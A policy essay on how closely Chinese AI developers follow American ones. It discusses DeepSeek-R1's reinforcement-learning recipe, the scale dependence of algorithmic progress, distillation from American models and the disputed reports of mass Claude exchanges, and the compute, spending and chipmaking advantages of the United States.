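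The second case comes from biology. In late 2020 DeepMind showed that its AlphaFold 2 could predict protein shapes far more accurately than any earlier program, but revealed only the outline of the design. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, a small academic team came close to matching it within seven months. The team's program, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80 on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored about 90, and used roughly half the compute. The team knew the general form of the network but had to work out the exact architecture and training method itself.

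### From OpenAI's o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI revealed much less about o1, its first reasoning model, which it previewed in September 2024. The company said that it had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to think at length before answering, and that o1 did better with more training and more time to think. It did not publish the method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. DeepSeek reported scores for both models on 11 benchmarks; o1 scored higher on six and R1 on five.

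DeepSeek explained its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It began with DeepSeek-V3, a model it had already pretrained, and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. A program then rewarded each answer for being correct and for following a set format. GRPO turns these rewards into a score for each answer by comparing it with the rest of its group:

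score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. PPO, the older standard method, normally trains a second model to estimate how well each answer should do. GRPO doesn't need the second model because it compares each answer with the others in the group.

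No person showed the model how to reason. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its own work and try different approaches.

This first version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a solution. DeepSeek therefore went back to V3 and built R1 in four stages:

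1. It trained the model on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It had the resulting model produce many solutions, kept the best, and trained on about 800,000 examples, roughly a quarter of which were not reasoning problems.
4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

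Nathan Lambert, in *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (Interconnects), treats this as a recipe for building a model like o1. OpenAI has never published its own recipe, which may differ.

Turning DeepSeek's V3 model into R1 cost much less than training V3. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* estimates that pretraining V3 took 3 × 10^24 operations, or about $5.3 million of chip time, and that turning it into R1 cost about $1 million more. The second figure now looks too high, because Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek generated about 65,000 answers in each training step, and DeepSeek later reported 512. OSS Report's *DeepSeek R1* puts the added training at 147,000 chip-hours (worth about $294,000), about 5 per cent of the chip-hours used for V3. None of these figures covers salaries or experiments.

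R1 was only partly a reconstruction of o1. DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1, and had already used it to improve a mathematics model. It had also spent much of 2024 developing V3, R1's base model, and Epoch AI considers building a good, cheap base model to be most of the difficulty. OpenAI's main contribution was to show that reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning was worth doing on a large scale. DeepSeek might well have discovered this alone, but nobody knows how much longer it would have taken.

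Competitors matched o1 much faster than they had matched GPT-3, although OpenAI had revealed less about it. Cost is a likely explanation. A company that wanted its own GPT-3 had to pretrain a new model, while one that wanted its own o1 could add a little training to a model it already had. Ho has heard, though this is hearsay, that Anthropic rebuilt the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before then, which would make the true delays longer than those measured from the announcement. Still, an advance that developers can add to existing models will probably reach China within months, while one that needs a much larger base model will be delayed until Chinese developers have the chips to train it.

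### Whether methods work better with more compute

A follower short of chips would also gain less from a new method if the method worked best on large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that this was true of the most important advances between 2012 and 2023. Earlier researchers had estimated that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 over those years. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for that figure by training small models with and without particular improvements. Together, these improvements reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9. Adding other studies' estimates for better data and a few other changes raised the total to about 76.

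They then trained models of different sizes to compare the transformer with the LSTM, the kind of network it replaced. The transformer needed about an eighth as much compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a better one. They extended this trend to the largest models of 2023 and multiplied three savings:

- a factor of 352 from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer
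- a factor of 3.7 from compute-optimal scaling
- a factor of 2.6 from everything else

The product is roughly 3,360. The first two savings grow with compute, and they make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

On these figures, the combined saving roughly doubles each time compute rises tenfold. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would get about half as much benefit from the same methods, so its effective compute would be a twentieth of the leader's instead of a tenth. But the figures compare present methods with the LSTM, which every serious developer abandoned years ago. Chinese companies already have the transformer, and they train models large enough to get most of its benefit. Scale dependence would hold them back further only if the next important methods also worked best on the largest models.

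Some evidence suggests that certain AI techniques help more at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the benefit of mixture-of-experts grew with compute, although they disagree about its size. One found a sevenfold saving at 10^22 operations, and the other found a twentyfold saving at 10^20. Reinforcement learning may follow the same pattern, because a model gets no reward to learn from on problems it never solves. Forethought considers this likely but says that nobody has measured it properly. It adds that more compute also makes such methods easier to discover, since even a crude experiment can detect a large improvement.

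The study's main weakness is its long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, about five orders of magnitude short of the models the researchers applied the trend to. It also argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test. Data may spread differently from algorithms, because developers can buy it or generate it with someone else's model.

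*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests another cause. Researchers may have developed methods for large models because their budgets were growing. If so, Chinese researchers with small budgets would look for methods that suit those budgets, and might find them. A shortage of chips seems to have encouraged DeepSeek's work on efficiency, but Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* finds that the company's most useful innovations also work best at scale.

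*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It used each model's compute, release date and developer to explain its score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance, but methods mattered much more for weaker models. The compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell fiftyfold, and the most efficient developer got about 60 times as much from its compute as small developers did.

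If this is right, a follower that learns good methods can make cheap and capable models, but it needs chips to reach the frontier. The result for the best models is less certain than it looks, because it relies on an estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4.5, a figure OpenAI has not published. The data also end before most reasoning models were released, and the method counts only pretraining.

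### Whether inventing or copying favours developers with less compute

In an essay, Ho asks whether companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up. Anthropic, for instance, spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Ho doubts that companies with less compute invent new techniques faster than richer ones. Richer companies can run more experiments, benefit more from methods that work best at scale, and pay junior researchers roughly twice as much as DeepSeek does. They also produced many of the biggest past advances, including scaling laws and reasoning models.

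Ho is also sceptical about copying. Even if a follower learned a new method on the day of its release, it might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would move on in the meantime. Leaders can copy followers too, especially followers that publish their weights. And if copying really saved a company the cost of research, its experiments should be cheap compared with its final training runs. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments. Ho concludes that neither inventing nor copying is likely to make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. (The essay is more optimistic about training on the leaders' outputs.)

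The best argument against Ho is that some inventions have needed little compute. Barnett found that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 techniques with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with just eight modern chips. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. But the estimate includes only the experiments in each technique's original paper, not failed attempts or later tests on large models. Excluding techniques that needed almost no compute, the compute used to develop a typical new technique has also been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

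A second argument is that a company with few chips can beat a much richer one, as DeepSeek did. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with export controls. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours on better chips and did no better. But Meta was not the most efficient American developer, and Epoch AI guessed in early 2025 that DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American companies in efficiency. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company's problem is access to advanced chips and has never been money.

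The small size of the gap is perhaps the strongest evidence. If Scott Alexander is right that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth a lead of one to two years, Zhipu should be at least a year behind. In October its best model was only six to seven months behind at hacking. Zhipu has made up much of the difference, whether through copied methods, Chinese inventions, training on American models or more computing power than its accounts show.

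Ho's conclusion is also compatible with an American slowdown having a large effect, because copying may help both sides about equally and still account for much of China's speed. The evidence from MiniMax and Zhipu limits how much of that speed can come from copying, since companies that use most of their research compute for experiments are already doing a good deal of their own research and could continue it without a leader to follow. Epoch AI's comparison is rough, however, because it had to match partial accounts with estimates for models released a few months later.

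### Secrecy in America and techniques from China

American companies now explain much less about their models. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, architecture, data and training method from its 2023 report on the model, citing competition and safety. In 2022, Cottier had estimated a 70 per cent chance that the leading developers would publish less. By then, OpenAI had already held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months and DeepMind the Gopher paper for nine, and Cottier believed both delays had significantly slowed the spread of such models.

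Companies have a particular reason to hide their models' reasoning. The third stage of R1's training suggested that a few hundred thousand worked solutions are enough to turn an ordinary model into a good reasoner, so a competitor could learn a lot if o1 displayed its solutions in full.

Secrecy probably delays followers without stopping them. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how weaker developers catch up, concludes that they would do so more slowly if leading companies kept their advances to themselves, but would still catch up in the long run as long as some progress continued to spread. The case of o1 shows that little needs to spread when the follower is already well prepared.

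Techniques also spread from China to the United States, helped by the detailed reports and open weights that many Chinese developers still publish. Meta used rotary position embedding in Llama 3, and American developers of open models, such as the Allen Institute for AI, have adopted GRPO. Some ideas go back and forth. Meta researchers in the United States and France published multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several fragments of text at once, in April 2024. By December DeepSeek had adapted it for V3 and published its own version. American companies that keep their methods secret can use Chinese techniques without disclosing it, so outsiders don't know how much these companies have gained.

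AI Under Heaven credits Chinese developers with leading the world in research on efficiency, but argues that they mostly use it to build products that imitate American ones. Some Chinese developers agree. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, has said that Chinese breakthroughs have made models more efficient without developing the underlying principles. Liang warned in 2024 that unless China closed the gap between originality and imitation, it would "forever be a follower".

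## How much Chinese developers gain from training on American models

A company that copies a method still has to train a model with it. Distillation, in which the company's model learns from a stronger model's output, also saves part of that training. Nobody has directly measured how much distillation reduces China's lag, so the common estimate that it cuts the lag roughly in half depends on small experiments and an uncertain growth rate.

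### How distillation works

Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 to pass the abilities of a large model to a smaller one that was cheaper to run. Companies still do this with their own models, and Google makes its Gemini Flash models this way, according to Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. A developer can also use another company's model as the teacher:

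1. The developer prepares many prompts that call for the skill it wants, such as fixing faults in software.
2. The teacher answers them, ideally with its reasoning.
3. The developer throws out the bad answers, for example by running the code against tests.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers fragment by fragment, as in pretraining.
5. It usually continues with reinforcement learning, in which the student learns from its own attempts.

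Distillation saves the most compute when the teacher model needed a lot of reinforcement learning to acquire the skill. Suppose a model can solve a certain problem once in 1,000 attempts. If it makes 16 attempts at a time, as DeepSeek's R1 did in training, about 98 per cent of the groups contain no correct answer. GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1, cannot improve the model using those groups, because all 16 answers get the same reward. A teacher that has already been through this training might solve the problem at the first attempt, and the student can learn from every line of the solution. Reinforcement learning now takes most of American companies' compute, so a competitor can save a lot of compute by skipping some of it.

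CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank that wants the US government to act against the practice, says that besides copying a stronger model's answers, developers can have it invent training tasks, clean data or grade the work of the model they are training. A good American grader can therefore improve a Chinese company's own reinforcement learning on tasks where checking the work takes a strong model, such as translating a large program into another language.

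### DeepSeek's experiment with smaller models

In January 2025, DeepSeek published an experiment using its own teacher model and training data. It trained several smaller models, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, on about 800,000 examples it had prepared while building R1, without any further reinforcement learning. Epoch AI lists the results on AIME, MATH (a broader set of competition problems) and GPQA (a set of very hard science questions). Active parameters are those a model uses for each fragment of text.

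| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model scored close to its teacher, R1, on all three tests. The smallest did well on MATH but scored less than half as high as R1 on the other two, so there is a limit to how much a small model can learn from a larger one.

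DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples. That version scored 47 per cent on AIME, compared with 72.6 per cent for the distilled one, so distillation worked much better for a model of this size. DeepSeek added that surpassing the teacher model would probably still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

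The R1 experiment is weaker evidence about broad ability. In his Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho estimates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA but at least a hundredfold on MATH, and he finds the large difference suspicious. Both tests have short answers that a computer can check, as did many of R1's training examples. In an earlier experiment, in 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained models on ChatGPT's ordinary answers. The models picked up ChatGPT's style but hardly improved on tests of knowledge and programming. The models trained on R1's output may have done better because they saw step-by-step reasoning.

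Ho looked for signs that distillation has a broader effect. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only one of several improvements. OpenAI's smaller models are probably distilled from its larger ones, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time, though the mini models are worse at recalling facts. Ho tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed severalfold across a broad range of tasks, which would narrow but not remove a tenfold disadvantage.

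None of this directly tests what the leading Chinese companies do now. The models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs started out much weaker than R1. Kimi K3 is an enormous model, and the American model it learns from is only a few months ahead, so it has less to gain from each example.

### The evidence of scale

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers to use Claude's answers to build competing models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. All three were interested in skills such as reasoning, programming and the use of software tools, and DeepSeek also used Claude as a grader. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic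 model within 24 hours of its release. If that is accurate, MiniMax cared a lot about learning from the newest model, and a slowdown or a release delay would keep that model from it.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert thought DeepSeek's share was too small to make a noticeable difference, but he took the other two companies' use more seriously. CNAS cites his estimate that the exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models process. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on examples containing 6.4 billion tokens.

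The numbers in September were far larger. Anthropic's new report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covered more than 180 million messages that five Chinese companies had collected in five months, according to Hindustan Times. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the figures for four of them:

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
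|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | More than 3.4 million | June and July |

In June, Anthropic had attributed only 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba over the six weeks to 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Either Alibaba began collecting exchanges much faster that summer or the June count was incomplete.

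If the 180 million exchanges in the September report were as long as Lambert thinks the earlier ones were, they would contain roughly 1.7 to 4.5 trillion tokens. Some were probably of little use for training. Infobae reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers, so part of the total was ordinary customer use. Anthropic also said that Alibaba used Claude to build training software and research model designs, which is a separate benefit from gaining training data.

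All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it named and wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation. Outsiders can't inspect its logs. Its accusation does have some support. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Chinese models also sometimes call themselves Claude or ChatGPT, but this is weak evidence of distillation because the internet is now full of text those models wrote.

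The Chinese replies have mostly been general. China's Commerce Ministry said the US government's accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Alibaba did not respond to the Global Times in June. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who said distillation was a common technique and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic's September report named SenseTime too. Tom's Hardware mentions that several leading Chinese developers deny owing their progress to distillation. In August, however, according to AI Under Heaven, the Communist Party magazine Qiushi defended the practice as legitimate, which is closer to a justification than a denial.

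### From a compute advantage to months

The best-known estimate of the benefit comes from IFP. As ChinaTalk reports it, American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese companies, which should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation lets Chinese companies make up about 6.5 of those months. It bases this partly on DeepSeek's experiment with R1.

A simple formula reproduces these numbers. It is a reconstruction, and IFP may have calculated them differently:

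months = 12 × ln(ratio) / ln(yearly growth of effective compute)

If the leader's effective compute grows thirteenfold a year, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute is about 13 months behind (12 × ln 16 / ln 13). A follower with a quarter of it is about 6.5 months behind. To cut the lead from 13 months to 6.5, distillation would therefore have to help the follower as much as a fourfold increase in compute, which is the figure that 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives.

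Thirteenfold annual growth in effective compute, which combines the compute used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms, is plausible. Hampton (2025), in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, cites research showing that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halved every eight to nine months between 2012 and 2023, so efficiency improved by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 a year. If developers also increase the compute in their largest training runs four- or fivefold each year, as they did for much of the past decade, effective compute grows by a factor of 10 to 14 a year.

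Other growth rates give very different answers. The table keeps the compute ratio at 16 and assumes that Chinese models are actually 6.5 months behind.

| Yearly growth of effective compute | Lead expected from compute alone | Months that Chinese developers have made up | Efficiency gain this would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 20.7 months | 14.2 | 6.7 times |
| 13 times | 13.0 months | 6.5 | 4.0 times |
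| 30 times | 9.8 months | 3.3 | 2.5 times |
| 60 times | 8.1 months | 1.6 | 1.7 times |
| 170 times | 6.5 months | 0 | None |

When effective compute grows faster, a given advantage in chips amounts to a shorter lead, which leaves less for distillation to explain. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an essay from MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, suggests that the lower rows are possible. It found that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the data, even before counting growth in chips. A comment on the essay objects that a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, account for most of this result. Their developers had used a lot of compute inefficiently, so later models could easily match their performance with less. This seems a good reason not to apply the 60-fold figure to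 the whole frontier.

The recent acceleration is harder to dismiss. If progress becomes twice as fast, the yearly factor rises from 13 to 13 squared, or 169. At that rate, 16 times the compute would be worth only about 6.5 months, even without distillation. The last row doesn't describe the present gap, which mostly built up before or during the acceleration. But 13 months is probably too high an estimate for the future.

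Epoch AI measured an average lag of seven months, which is close to the 13-month lead expected from compute minus the 6.5 months that IFP attributes to training on American models. This match seems to support IFP's estimate, but it leaves almost no room for copied methods and Chinese inventions, which should also have shortened the gap. According to ChinaTalk, following the United States is worth more than 6.5 months in total, and unreleased models make the true American lead about two months longer than it looks. Both claims can be right only if the compute advantage is worth at least 15 months. But a compute ratio of nine, which Parrack uses, would reduce the expected lead from 13 months to about ten.

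Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in Hindustan Times, also estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. Ho's guess of a several-fold saving is consistent with that. Their agreement is weaker support than it appears, because evidence is so scarce that IFP and Ho both relied on DeepSeek's experiment.

Even if IFP's estimate is right, it measures how far behind China is, so it doesn't show that distillation doubles China's speed. Under the formula, a developer that doesn't distill stays 13 months behind the leader but advances just as fast, provided its effective compute grows as fast. Distillation also stops helping once the student model matches its teacher. If the United States halted, Chinese developers might catch up in about six months, then need roughly another six months before their own compute could take them further. This assumes that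 their effective compute would keep growing thirteenfold a year without new American methods, which is optimistic.

### Reasons to think distillation matters less

Toner told the Senate committee that distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies can follow so closely. Distillation gives them training data, but they still need chips, researchers and a good base model. CNAS replies that well-funded companies would not collect so much data if it did not help. It also accepts that measuring the benefit properly would require training the same large model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

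Chinese companies' own reinforcement learning is an important part of their progress. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay written at the American developer Zyphra, argues that distilled examples mostly prepare a model for reinforcement learning and that the big improvements come afterwards. R1-Zero supports this, since it learned to reason without such examples.

Distillation can still help a lot by giving the student model a better starting point. If a teacher's examples raise the success rate of the earlier model from one in 1,000 attempts to one in 20, the share of groups with at least one correct answer rises from under 2 per cent to 56 per cent, and reinforcement learning can begin to work. The student's later progress would come from its own training, though it might never have got that far without the teacher. This is one reason it is hard to say what share of a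 model's ability comes from distillation.

Some Chinese models have outperformed the American models they were supposedly trained on. In April, the White House said that distilled models match the originals only on selected benchmarks. Lebovic replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026) that this was no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. In July, Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to lead the coding ranking run by Arena, a company that compares AI models, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Imitation alone would rarely produce such results, so the developers must have added something of their own. These results are still exceptions, though, and AISI found that even GLM 5.1's successor was four to seven months behind at hacking.

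Interconnected, a newsletter whose author visited most of the leading Chinese developers, describes distillation as a shortcut for independent companies that lack data, and one that technology giants need less because they have data from their other products. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba, a technology giant, of collecting more than any other company, which casts doubt on that argument. Interconnected's other argument, that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback, still seems sound. Producing specialised training data takes no rare machinery, and Chinese suppliers would have a reason to start selling it if developers lost access. The Zyphra essay likewise argues that China has enough experts to write good training data, and that its developers distil because models are cheaper than people.

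Western companies train on Chinese models too. According to *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, the American start-up Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model itself but began the next stage of training with data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Sequoia notes that this was legal, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid similar use of their models. An American start-up may therefore learn American techniques from a Chinese model. Distillation thus looks normal for companies that are behind, but this doesn't show that the dependence is mutual at the frontier, where American companies have no stronger Chinese model to learn from.

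### ByteDance's decision not to distil

In July 2026, ByteDance banned the distillation of every model it did not build, and it has lost ground as a result. The ban looks like a natural experiment, though it may have changed less than its scope suggests. AI Under Heaven reports that ByteDance had already banned the distillation of closed models in 2023, after using OpenAI's products for that purpose. Formally, the new rule mainly extended the ban to open-weight models.

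If ByteDance's staff obeyed the earlier rule, the company had gone three years without training directly on the leading American models and was still one of China's strongest developers. Neither Anthropic's September report nor the American agencies' list names ByteDance, which is consistent with its staff having obeyed. The company could still have benefited indirectly, because it was free to learn from Chinese open-weight models whose developers had used Claude. If its staff ignored the earlier rule, the ban changed how it trained its models more, and its decline relative to competitors is stronger evidence that distillation matters.

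ByteDance's motives for the ban are also unclear. The Chinese outlet LatePost reported that ByteDance's founder wanted to get ahead, while the American outlet The Information reported that the company wanted to avoid angering the White House. Either way, ByteDance has income from other businesses, so it is a poor guide to what smaller companies could do.

### The restrictions of autumn 2026

A better test began in the autumn, when Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences. Both companies now hide their models' full reasoning and look for signs of distillation, and Anthropic charges for suspicious requests even when Claude refuses to answer. Anthropic says that on its newest models, only the account that produced a piece of hidden reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse it. It also says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90 to 99 per cent less data. Hindustan Times reports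 that the measures might cost Anthropic 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 per cent of attempts and now succeed in under 1 per cent.

Cutting the data by 99 per cent would not necessarily cut the benefit by as much. One per cent of the 1.7 to 4.5 trillion tokens estimated above is 17 to 45 billion, several times what DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. The remaining data may be less useful without the reasoning, but companies can keep using what they have already collected.

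The restrictions also protect some skills better than others. In mathematics, the final answer may be a single number, and a model learns little from it without the reasoning. A programming agent's actions, such as editing a file or running a test, often stay visible to the customer, and ChinaTalk points out that a developer can train on those. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies have gained more from American models in programming than in any other skill. Programming is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research. Anthropic expects distillers to find ways round its defences.

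So far, the results are hard to interpret. Tom's Hardware based its nine-month forecast partly on reports that DeepSeek is struggling with the restrictions and that Zhipu has postponed releases. But Zhipu's reported problem was a chip shortage, because Washington had restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips at about the same time. The change to the Artificial Analysis index also makes the comparison harder. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese model was still only three months behind on 3 December.

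That model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in early November, so Moonshot probably collected most of its training data before the restrictions. The effect of the restrictions should be clearer in models that developers train from the start of 2027. If IFP is right and the defences hold, the gap should keep widening towards a year, unless faster progress reduces the value of America's chips. If Interconnected is right, the gap should widen for a few months and then narrow again as Chinese companies find other sources of data.

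## How concentrated computing power, money and researchers are in the United States

A Chinese developer that lost access to American models could pay people to write training data instead, but American chips would be much harder to replace. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that about 72 per cent of the AI computing power added from 2022 to June 2026 went to the United States and less than 10 per cent to China, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, leaving roughly a fifth for all other countries. The American share was just over 60 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024 and rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

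Frontier developers are even more concentrated. Every company whose model has topped the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 is American, and China is the only other country with several serious challengers.

### Why the ratios differ

Estimates of the American advantage in chips range from 3 to 1 to 50 to 1, mainly because they count different things.

The lowest figure counts chips without adjusting for their speed. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from a Washington think tank, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. Many of China's chips are weak, which is why, in the Epoch AI study, it received 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but less than 10 per cent of the computing power. Researchers therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they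 divide a chip's peak speed by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022.

The largest estimates of the American lead compare what each country's companies produce. 80,000 Hours says that American companies produce about 50 times as much AI computing power as Chinese companies, although factories in Taiwan make most of the American chips. Epoch AI compares only the leading company in each country, and expects Huawei's output in 2026 to be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. These figures understate how much computing power China has, because it also uses American chips.

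IFP's ratio of 16 to 1 is for compute used in training, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. It can hardly cover all AI compute, because the United States would then have the equivalent of about 74 million H100s, 16 times IFP's total of 4.6 million for China. Epoch AI expects Nvidia, the largest supplier, to ship only 23 million worldwide in 2026. Parrack's ratio of 9 to 1 covers all AI compute in the two countries and would give the United States a more plausible 41 million.

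Parrack's other ratio, 3.5 to 1, compares the compute of a leading American developer with that of its Chinese counterpart. Both ratios can be right if China's compute is concentrated in fewer organisations. For example, if the American developer had 10 per cent of its country's compute, the Chinese one would have about 26 per cent of China's.

| American advantage | Source | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
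| About 50 to 1 | 80,000 Hours | AI computing power produced by each country's companies |
| More than 25 to 1 | Epoch AI | Output of Nvidia and Huawei in 2026 |
| 16 to 1 | IFP, in ServerNews | Compute for training |
| 9 to 1 | Parrack | All AI compute in each country |
| More than 7 to 1 | Epoch AI, in Banyan Hill | New compute supplied from 2022 to June 2026 |
| 3.5 to 1 | Parrack | One leading developer in each country |
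| 3 to 1 | CSIS | Number of AI chips at the end of 2025 |

The 9 to 1 and 3.5 to 1 ratios are the most useful for judging how fast China could advance alone. The production ratios matter more for judging how China would manage if it lost access to American chips.

### Money

American companies also spend far more. Goldman Sachs projected that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, and that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would spend about $102 billion (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). Brookings puts the American figure at $650 billion, leaving out Oracle. Spending is growing at about the same rate in both countries, so the ratio of roughly 7.5 to 1 in Goldman's figures is fairly stable.

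Private investment in AI was even more lopsided in 2025, at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. But these figures leave out much of the Chinese government's funding.

Chinese companies also get less computing power for their money when they buy Chinese chips. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's B300, at about $40,000, does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 950DT would at an assumed price of $20,000. The two chips can move the same amount of data per dollar, but that often matters more for running a finished model than for training one. A shortage of good chips therefore hurts Chinese companies most in training more advanced models.

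### Who makes the chips

An AI chip's two main parts are the logic die, a piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which quickly feed data to the die. No country makes the most advanced chips alone.

| Step | What happens | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software | Nvidia, AMD and Google, US |
| Lithography machines | A toolmaker builds the machines that print circuits onto silicon with light | ASML, Netherlands |
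| Fabrication | A factory prints and etches the logic dies | TSMC, Taiwan |
| Memory | A factory makes memory chips and stacks them | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea; Micron, US |
| Packaging | A plant joins logic and memory with thousands of tiny wires | TSMC, Taiwan |

China can do some version of every step of chipmaking except build the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. ASML is the only company that makes them, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. Heffernan writes in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that a less advanced Chinese machine, announced in 2023, has never gone into use.

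China's main chip factory, SMIC, uses older ASML machines and prints each pattern in several passes, which is slow and causes defects. Heffernan cites a CNAS estimate that 26 per cent of SMIC's advanced dies work, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC. SMIC's best process also fits half as many transistors into the same area as the process TSMC will use for Nvidia's next chips.

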